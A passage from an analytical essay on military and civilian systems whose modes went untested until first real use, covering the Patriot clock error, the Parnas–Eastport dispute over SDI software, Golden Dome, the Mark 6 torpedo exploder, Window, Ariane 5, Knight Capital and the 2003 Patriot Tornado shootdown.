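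During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated the problem as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concluded that the failure was not a "normal accident", since people understood the cause and had a fix ready.

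The case supports Ding's account of the cause, but it also shows why unexercised settings are dangerous. The developers misjudged how the Patriot's operators would run it in a real war. Better contact with the crews might have corrected this, if the crews knew how they would run it. Ding acknowledges that even operators who take part in development can't anticipate every situation, and cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defense systems need vastly different software settings for field tests and real use. A successful field test may therefore reveal little about the settings a crew would use in war.

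Ding tested the theory on four cases. Three are accidents: the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the US cruiser *Vincennes* in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the collision of the destroyer *John McCain* in 2017. In the fourth, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, developers kept revising the software in response to feedback from its users, and Ding found that this can reduce safety risks. Four selected cases can show that development practices matter, but not how often those practices cause accidents compared with complexity or poor training.

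Ding's remedy is harder to apply to a secret mode, because frequent revision depends on frequent use and the few operators with clearance may differ from the crews who will use the mode in war. For settings that aren't secret, early simulator trials with ordinary crews should catch confusing controls and wrong assumptions about use, whether or not Perrow was right about the faults that remain.

### Parnas and the missile shield

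In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to have layers of sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit, controlled by a computer network. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, and it would do all this for real only in a nuclear war.

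Computer scientist David Parnas, who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel in June 1985. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody could ever trust the program's software.

Part of the argument applied to software in general. In an analog circuit within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so tests at a few points show roughly what happens between them. Software has a huge number of separate states and no such continuity. A program that correctly tracks 400 targets and 402 targets could still fail at 401. Programmers test and correct a program until they are finding new errors slowly enough to release it, and users find many of the rest. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter,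 and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

The missile shield would have no such period of correction. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would probably end within an hour or two, leaving no time to rewrite code and little time for people to intervene. The programmers also wouldn't know the characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. They couldn't predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, so they couldn't calculate the heaviest load the computers would have to handle.

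Designers sometimes write software that loses performance gradually when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen this work only when past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. A missile shield under attack would meet none of these conditions.

*Computing for SDI* (JMC 1985), a short note probably by the computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas also argued that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. He expected little help from artificial intelligence, by which he mostly meant the rule-based programs of the time. Programmers added a rule whenever they found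 a case that the old rules didn't cover, and he found the results even harder to predict than ordinary code.

Parnas, summarizing experience up to 1985, claimed that no large software system had ever gone into service without extensive realistic testing. This supports his conclusion that even if the builders of an untested system succeeded, they could never be confident that they had. It doesn't prove that such a system must fail.

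### The Eastport answer

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, met for 17 days that summer. It concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that technology that could be ready in several years would be enough to produce the necessary software, if the whole defense was suitably designed. It agreed with Parnas that no full-scale test was possible short of war. It also warned that computer systems with complex interactions may seem to work perfectly under light loads and then fail under heavy ones.

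The panel pointed out that the United States had confidence in its nuclear attack force even though nobody could fully test that either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80% of those missiles to work, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's. The panel wanted a defense with the same property, in which groups of satellites would fight largely on their own and use information from other groups only if it was available. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how all of them would perform. In Perrow's terms, this would loosen the coupling between the parts. The panel also recommended regularly testing the deployed system with simulated attacks.

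Some functions, such as central command authority and combining measurements from neighboring sensors, would have to stay tightly coordinated. For others, such as preventing two weapons from shooting at the same missile, the panel found that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20%.

A simple model suggests when that figure is plausible. Suppose 1,000 interceptors face 1,000 warheads and each interceptor has a 40% chance of destroying its target. With perfect coordination, every warhead gets one interceptor and 40% of them are destroyed. If each interceptor picks a warhead at random, the expected share is about 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%, so coordination improves the result by about a fifth. If the interceptors never miss, perfect coordination destroys every warhead and random choice destroys about 63%, so coordination improves the result by 58%. In this model, the defender loses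 more by keeping the groups independent when its interceptors are more accurate.

The analogy with attacking missiles also depends on failures being independent. If each of 1,000 missiles has its own 20% chance of failing, about 800 will work, and the number will almost always be within 40 of that. If there is a 20% chance that one shared software fault disables them all, the average is still 800, but either all 1,000 work or none do. Separate satellite groups would presumably run much of the same code and use the same descriptions of Soviet decoys, so a test of three groups might show very little about a decoy that could fool every group. The panel also credited the attack force with diversity, since bombers, submarines and land-based missiles have different weaknesses. A defense built from copies of one design would lack that diversity.

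The Eastport design could therefore limit the spread of some failures and make testing far more informative, but it could not remove common-mode failures or reveal what the enemy had kept hidden.

### The 1988 verdict

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the dispute, and the office's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put together the Eastport report. In *SDI* (1988), the office judged that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic failure the first time the system fought a real war. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, and it arbitrarily defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance.

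This was much closer to Parnas's view than to Eastport's. The agency noted that large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many changes. It found no existing system that was an adequate model for developing and testing a full missile defense, and it thought the software might fail even the more realistic peacetime tests.

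The finding was an expert judgment that did not include a numerical probability, and a probability worth taking seriously could be well below half. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* made the finding sound stronger by reporting that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether the warning was right.

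SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They said the military had already deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests. Minuteman is weak evidence for their case, because its missiles can work independently and have never been used in war. Aegis is a better comparison, because it connects sensors and weapons in a complicated, fast-moving task. But the Navy could run Aegis at sea for years and correct what went wrong, an opportunity that Parnas said a missile shield would lack.

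### Golden Dome

The same problem has returned with Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States, which includes interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat grows. Its most automated behavior would then be reserved for war. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, had gone further, arguing that the short timelines require command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

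Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program but ask who will decide that the threat has grown, and which shots the machine may then take alone. They want officials to write these rules and exercise them long before they are needed. They write that the government has paid for sensors and interceptors, but that its awards include no rule connecting the two, no model for rehearsing such a rule and no test to prove it.

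Much of the public dispute has been about who checks the tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 people to 46. Unnamed sources in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) said the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome testing were part of the reason. A Pentagon spokesman told CNN that the decision was meant to remove duplicated work and had nothing to do with Golden Dome. The office later dropped 94 of the 251 programs it oversaw. According to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), two Democratic lawmakers complained that some of the dropped programs could form part of Golden Dome.

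Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reported that by March 2026 a consortium of nine companies had run a live demonstration of Golden Dome's command network, which Guetlein said was on course for operational use by 2028. The first large-scale tests followed, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Larger tests are to follow over the next year if Congress funds them.

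Gibson also described the architecture as "absolutely based on disaggregation," which sounds like Eastport's advice, though physically separate parts can still depend on one another from second to second. An opinion piece in DefenseScoop urged the Pentagon to require cybersecurity assessments of the entire architecture as well as its components. The Pentagon hasn't published the design, so outsiders can't tell whether tests of a few parts would show how the whole system would perform.

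Only parts of Parnas's argument have therefore returned. Officials and critics are debating oversight, automation and test capacity, but few if any prominent participants seem to make his central claim that nobody can trust such software before its first war. Gopalaswamy and Dant come close when they ask for rehearsed rules. Their model is Israel's system of automatic public warnings, which had thousands of real launches to practice on. Golden Dome's interceptors may have no real attacks to practice on before the first one that matters. A false launch from orbit during a crisis could also look like an attack, whereas a false warning sends people to shelters unnecessarily.

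## Case histories of devices and code left unused until needed

Parnas and the Eastport panel argued about a system that nobody ever built. Other devices and programs sat idle for years before they had to work, and investigators have documented some of these cases. Two of the cases here are military secrets from the Second World War, an American torpedo exploder that failed and British foil strips that worked. The other two, a rocket and a stock-trading program, are civilian and did not involve secrecy, but they are useful because investigators published step-by-step accounts of how the software failed, which militaries rarely do.

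### The Mark 6 torpedo exploder

By the 1920s, navies were building warships with armor and outer compartments that absorbed the blast of a torpedo against the side. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a torpedo that would explode underneath a ship, where the hull had no armor. In June 1922 it started a secret project at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. The resulting Mark 6 exploder contained a coil of wire around a magnetic core. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, so the voltage in the coil changed as the torpedo passed beneath a ship. Vacuum tubes amplified this change to release a firing pin. A second mechanism released the pin if the torpedo hit the ship's side instead.

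The Bureau feared that other navies would develop countermeasures or redesign their hulls if they learned of the device. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's official history of the Bureau, the fleet didn't know the exploder existed. Ships received the Mark 5, a dummy that was identical except for the magnetic feature, while a small group at Newport assembled and tested the real device in seclusion. The secrecy achieved little, since Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the war. The Bureau began training selected officers on the Mark 6 only in the summer of 1941.

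Live torpedoes and target ships were also expensive. Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the Newport station fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an obsolete submarine on 26 May 1926. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two. *Torpedoes* mentions only a successful first shot, on 8 May, but Matthews's *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011) and The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* also count two shots and one failure. A photograph caption in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* confirms the later date and calls this the only destructive test in 19 years of prewar development. The Navy therefore went to war with one success in two shots, which is compatible with almost any failure rate.

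American submarines first used the exploder in combat in December 1941, on the Mark 14 torpedo, which was also new to combat. In 45 attacks during the first weeks of the defense of Luzon, in the Philippines, they fired at least 96 Mark 14s and sank three ships. The Bureau blamed the crews, who blamed the torpedoes. According to Matthews, finding and fixing the causes took 21 months, largely because three faults masked one another.

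The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. Early in 1942 the Bureau made this worse by advising crews to set them ten feet below the target's keel. Many then passed about 20 feet below the keel, often too far away for the exploder to react or the blast to do much damage. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, decided to measure the error. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through a fishing net at Albany on 20 and 21 June 1942, and they ran an average of 11 feet too deep. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau told the fleet about the error on 1 August.

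Once crews corrected the depth, they noticed more torpedoes exploding too early. A shallower torpedo entered the ship's magnetic field before it reached the hull, and the exploder could go off as much as 50 feet short. The strength of the signal also varied with magnetic latitude, but Newport had done most of its testing in one place. An early explosion looked much like a hit through a periscope, so nobody knew how common the problem was. Submariners estimated that it affected 10% of their shots, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2%. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that seven would have hit if they hadn't exploded early. On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to turn off the magnetic feature, according to Cox and Blazich, though *Torpedoes*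 gives the date as 24 July.

Crews then depended entirely on the contact mechanism, and the number of duds rose. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The crew counted 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced any explosions. The captain took the last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where Lockwood was now in command. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped warheads onto steel plates. They found that the firing pin, which moved at right angles to the torpedo's course, stuck in its guides when the torpedo hit hard and squarely, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Lighter parts made the contact exploder reliable by October.

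The faults could also cancel each other out. Some torpedoes aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it by mistake, where the magnetic feature set them off. Records were also poor. An official report in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, and the Bureau took such figures as evidence that its weapon was sound.

Nets, cliffs and steel plates were all available in peacetime, but a flaw in the Navy's routine tests hid the depth error. The depth recorder measured water pressure, and Newport's engineers had placed it where the pressure on the moving torpedo differed from the pressure at its true depth. The torpedo's own depth control had the same defect, so their readings matched. Practice torpedoes also carried light, buoyant heads so that crews could recover them, while the explosive charge in the real warhead grew from 507 to 668 pounds. Crews always aimed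 practice shots to pass under the target, and nobody checked how far under they went.

The Bureau missed two warnings. In 1938 destroyers off California saw practice torpedoes surface with mud on their heads in 90 feet of water, but the Bureau's investigator mainly noticed signs of poor maintenance. In 1939 a visiting physicist took about a week to find four causes of early explosions at Newport and reported that the engineers there weren't using proper tests. The corrections the Bureau then ordered were inadequate. During the war its chief, Admiral William Blandy, made it permanent policy to test every torpedo device under conditions as close as possible to battle before adopting it.

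Secrecy explains only part of this, because only one of the three faults was in the secret part, the magnetic feature. The depth control was an ordinary component. If the dummy Mark 5 really was identical apart from the magnetic feature, the fleet had carried the faulty firing pin for years without shooting it at anything hard. Secrecy did prevent many trials of the magnetic feature, because practice torpedoes were already passing under ships and could have carried it.

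Other secret weapons of the same period were tested much more. Japan's Type 93 torpedo used compressed oxygen, which gave it a much longer range than American torpedoes. Its crews generally kept even their own shipmates from knowing what was in the oxygen tank. But the Japanese navy fired it extensively at real target ships and learned from several accidental explosions, and the torpedo sank two Dutch cruisers when the Allies first encountered it in February 1942. The American proximity fuze, which set off a shell near an aircraft, was also secret, and it destroyed three target drones in a demonstration before going into production. The comparison slightly favors the Type 93, since it exploded on contact and had no magnetic sensor that could fail. Even so, a navy could clearly keep a torpedo secret and test it properly if it was willing to pay for the targets.

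### Window and its German counterpart

Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)* describes the most effective version of Window, Britain's radar countermeasure, as strips of black paper backed with aluminum, 27 centimeters long and 2 centimeters wide, in one-pound bundles. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long, and 27 centimeters was about half the wavelength of the German Würzburg radar, which directed guns and night fighters. A cloud of strips produced an echo like an aircraft's, and a stream of bombers dropping many bundles could fill a radar screen with these false echoes.

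By early 1943 British tests had shown that Window would be highly effective, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. The government still withheld it until July for fear that the enemy would copy it. The fear was reasonable, since anyone who picked up a strip from a field could measure it and make more.

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers attacked Hamburg using Window for the first time. The British lost 12, or 1.5%. Their loss rate had averaged 4.1% in 1942 and had not improved in the first quarter of 1943. At that rate, they would have lost about 32. According to HistoryNet, German controllers panicked and ordered all aircraft to fly toward Hamburg and find their own targets. One night-fighter pilot, Rolf Angersbach, had slow-moving radar contacts all around him but found no aircraft where the radar showed them.

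The loss rate at Hamburg probably overstates Window's lasting benefit. British bombers attacked Essen the next night, and *103 Squadron RAF* puts their losses there at 3.7%, even though Window again disorganized the defenses. Compared with the 1942 average, the Hamburg rate would mean 26 fewer aircraft lost per 1,000 flights, and the Essen rate only four fewer. Essen was in the Ruhr, one of the most heavily defended parts of Germany, so the 1942 average is probably too low a baseline for it. German fighters soon began hunting by eye above burning cities, where they didn't need ground radar, and Germany later overhauled its night defenses. The surprise therefore helped only briefly, roughly as models of when to use a secret would predict.

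Window worked, as the British tests had indicated it would. It was much easier to test than the Mark 6, because a foil strip has no moving parts and its effect depends mainly on the wavelength of the enemy's radar. The British knew that wavelength, and paratroopers had captured parts of a Würzburg radar on the French coast in February 1942. Using Window also carried little risk, because if the strips had failed, the bombers would have been about as exposed as before.

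Germany had the same idea under the name Düppel and tested it in about 1942. By a common account, the Germans then stopped work for fear of disclosing it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* similarly says that Germany considered the idea but didn't pursue it because it would have given the RAF an effective tool against German radar. HistoryNet claims that a test was so successful that Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, stopped all research and also forbade work on countermeasures. The decision to stop seems well supported, but the ban on countermeasures is less certain because the RAF Museum doesn't mention it and neglect could equally explain the confusion over Hamburg.

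The Germans knew about the weakness in their radar and were still unprepared when the British exploited it. A military that tests a secret technique on its own equipment learns what an enemy could do with it. If it withholds the results from its radar crews, it loses the chance to prepare them for an attack.

### Ariane 5's first flight

The European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Its engineers had taken the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Its software included a routine for aligning the sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. The routine had run on many Ariane 4 flights but had never been run with Ariane 5's flight path, even in a simulation.

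The inquiry's chairman, the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the problem to a requirement more than ten years old (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). If controllers halted an Ariane 4 countdown in the last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they could miss the launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, or about 40 seconds into the flight, although its results were meaningless after liftoff. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

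Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the routine tried to convert a number related to that speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767. The software's specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down after any error of this type. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, stopped a twentieth of a second later.

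The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which processed it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off its boosters, and its self-destruct system destroyed it as designed.

The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save processing time, reasoning that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning held for Ariane 4, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The backup did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely strike two units at once. The same design error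 shut down both units, though their hardware was healthy, which is a common-mode failure.

Lions concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure if engineers had put the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial acceleration signals for the planned flight. Nobody ran this test, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because the test electronics weren't precise enough. Lions accepted that argument as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than none. After the accident, a simulation with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

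The same thing could happen to a reserve mode that engineers tested thoroughly on one aircraft and then installed on a faster one. Its test record would apply only to the old aircraft. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed. Aviation rules for deactivated code address the same concern. The ESA rule would have saved Ariane 5, but it doesn't help with war settings, because a military keeps them expecting to need them.

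### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

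The sequence of events comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

- From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, an on/off marker in each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
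- From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts.
- After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without stopping.
- Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers start Power Peg too.
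- After about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

That is nearly 1,500 trades a second and about $10 million lost a minute. The SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

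The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter and that a second check in 2012 could have found the missed server. Knight also had no mechanism to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A comparison would have caught the fault even if nobody knew its cause. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading.

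In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend test of its disaster recovery, because one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that problem but did not check more broadly whether its systems could send out bad orders for other reasons.

The failed repair at Knight is the part of the case most relevant to wartime settings. If the *Alder*'s new settings misbehaved, the captain would naturally want to go back to the old ones. At Knight, going back spread the fault because the incoming orders now carried a flag that the old code interpreted differently. A fleet could have the same problem if one ship missed a crisis update, or if half the ships returned to patrol settings while still receiving data in the wartime format. Returning to peacetime settings therefore needs its own rehearsal, especially with only some ships switched over.

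### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a type of failure is possible. The Ariane 5 accident showed that an identical backup can't be relied on to protect against a software error. Failures can also rise after a repair because the repair worked and uncovered another fault, as the history of the Mark 14 torpedo shows. Engineers can look for the same weaknesses in a new radar or launcher without knowing how common they are.

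These cases can't show how often unused modes fail when they are first used. Three of the four failed, but failures are more likely than successes to be investigated. If 5% of 1,000 modes failed on first use, and investigators published accounts of 80% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, the published record would contain 40 failures and 19 successes.

| True share of modes that fail | Share of failures among published cases |
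|---|---|
| 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

These publication rates are invented, but they show that a reader who finds nine failures in ten published cases can't tell whether the true failure rate is 20% or something quite different without knowing how investigators chose their cases. Window became famous because it worked spectacularly, but a reserve radio frequency that worked as expected would probably never get a case study.

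The bias could also go the other way for secret military modes, because their failures may go unreported. A government has good reasons to hide the failure of a mode it still hopes to repair and use, and a crew may not know that a mode failed, just as submariners mistook early explosions for hits. Engineers also correct many faults before anyone uses the equipment. Lions noted that reviews in a program the size of Ariane 5 deal with thousands of problems, and almost none of these become well known.

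Hindsight also affects the claim that a test would have caught the fault. The claim is most convincing for Ariane 5, where the missing test was simply a simulation of the planned flight. It is also fairly convincing for Knight, since programmers normally retest a function after moving part of it. It is harder to judge for the Mark 6's trouble with magnetic latitude. Matthews mentions a secret test at the equator in the early 1930s to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*, so the Navy had some chance to notice the problem. But someone still had to realize what the measurements meant for the exploder.

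A military could use its own records to estimate how often unused modes fail in war. It would have to list every unused mode before a war and then record how each one performed, including those that worked without incident. If it compiled the list afterward, people would mostly remember the modes that had caused trouble.

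## Investigations of air defense systems in combat

Failures in combat often leave better records than other failures. When an air defense unit misses a missile or shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators can question the crew, read the software and examine the wreckage. Governments have published at least part of what they learned about failures involving the US Army's Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003 and the Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* in 2024. These inquiries share the bias of other published case histories, but they show which faults persisted through years of peacetime use and why.

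A fault that appears in combat may come from a setting used only in war or from conditions the equipment had never encountered, or it may be a known problem that went unfixed for years. Only a faulty wartime setting would directly confirm the worry about unexercised modes. Investigators have not publicly blamed a wartime reserve mode in any of these cases, but this is fairly weak evidence that none was involved, because the full report on the events of 2003 is classified and the Navy redacted much of its report on the *Gettysburg*.

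### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in February 1991 was operating outside the conditions it was designed for. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing office, Patriot was designed for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and was meant to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army used it for the first time against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour, and crews kept it in permanent positions to guard bases and cities.

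Patriot's radar begins by searching the whole beam. When it detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and processes only the echoes from a small area, called the range gate, around that point. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, it discards the real missile's echo.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, starting from zero whenever the crew switched the computer on, and the computer then had to convert that count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The figures in GAO's report imply that the conversion lost about 95 billionths of a second per tick. There are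 36,000 ticks in an hour and 3.6 million in 100 hours, so the tiny loss added up:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. It never engaged the Scud that hit an Army barracks.

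The fault went unnoticed in earlier use because the shift grows with both running time and target speed. If a crew in Germany had run the system for four hours and tracked an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour, the gate would have been off by roughly 10 meters, and the next restart would have reset the error to zero. The Army could have repeated that exercise for years without losing a target because of the clock error.

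The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when its Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders hadn't, because they feared that the recorders could shut the system down. At the same rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials didn't calculate this because they assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours at a time. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long that was.

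Wartime transport delayed the new software, which reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. The crew could have kept the error small without it by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. A warning not to run the system for 20 hours without a restart would probably have been enough.

The Dhahran failure is mostly a case of unfamiliar conditions, made worse by a known fault that officials underestimated. The clock ran in every exercise, so it was not a dormant function, but it never ran long enough against a fast enough target to reveal its error. Engineers could have exposed the error in peacetime by leaving a system on for a week and feeding it simulated Scuds. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

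The clock error explains one missed Scud but little of Patriot's wider record in 1991, which set off a long public dispute. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute by comparing two Army studies with an analysis by scientists at MIT.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The 1991 war also changed how the Army used Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems to give a history of automatic mode.

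One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defense system that the military deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much easier to mistake for one another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to keep the automatic mode off because the mode was dangerous, not because it was secret. The mode stayed in the system partly because it was already available and partly for extreme situations in a war with the Soviet Union.

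In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had a reason to turn on the automatic mode, because Scuds arrive too fast for a person to approve each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot shot one down in that war. The Army emerged confident in the automatic mode. It then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training.

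A successful first use in combat can therefore increase the danger. The automatic mode had worked against a few dozen Scuds, as far as anyone could tell, but this was weak evidence of how it would behave around many friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of the problems with such automation in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the Army. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of that, but other investigators reached similar conclusions about the system.

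### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles, though its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot had no general role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile, as their rules allowed. It killed both men in the Tornado.

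The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found faults in nearly every safeguard that could have prevented the shootdown. The first fault it lists is the description of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's computer. Programmers had based this description on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made it so broad that the computer mistook a descending allied Tornado for one. The inquiry thought that a description based on Iraq's actual weapons would have been much tighter. However, a narrower description can miss an unexpected weapon.

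The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before takeoff, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The crew could follow the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF only if they knew that theirs was broken.

The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, though if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it presumably couldn't have answered in that mode either. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw little of what other units could see. The planners of the Tornado's route home hadn't allowed for the positions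 of the Patriots.

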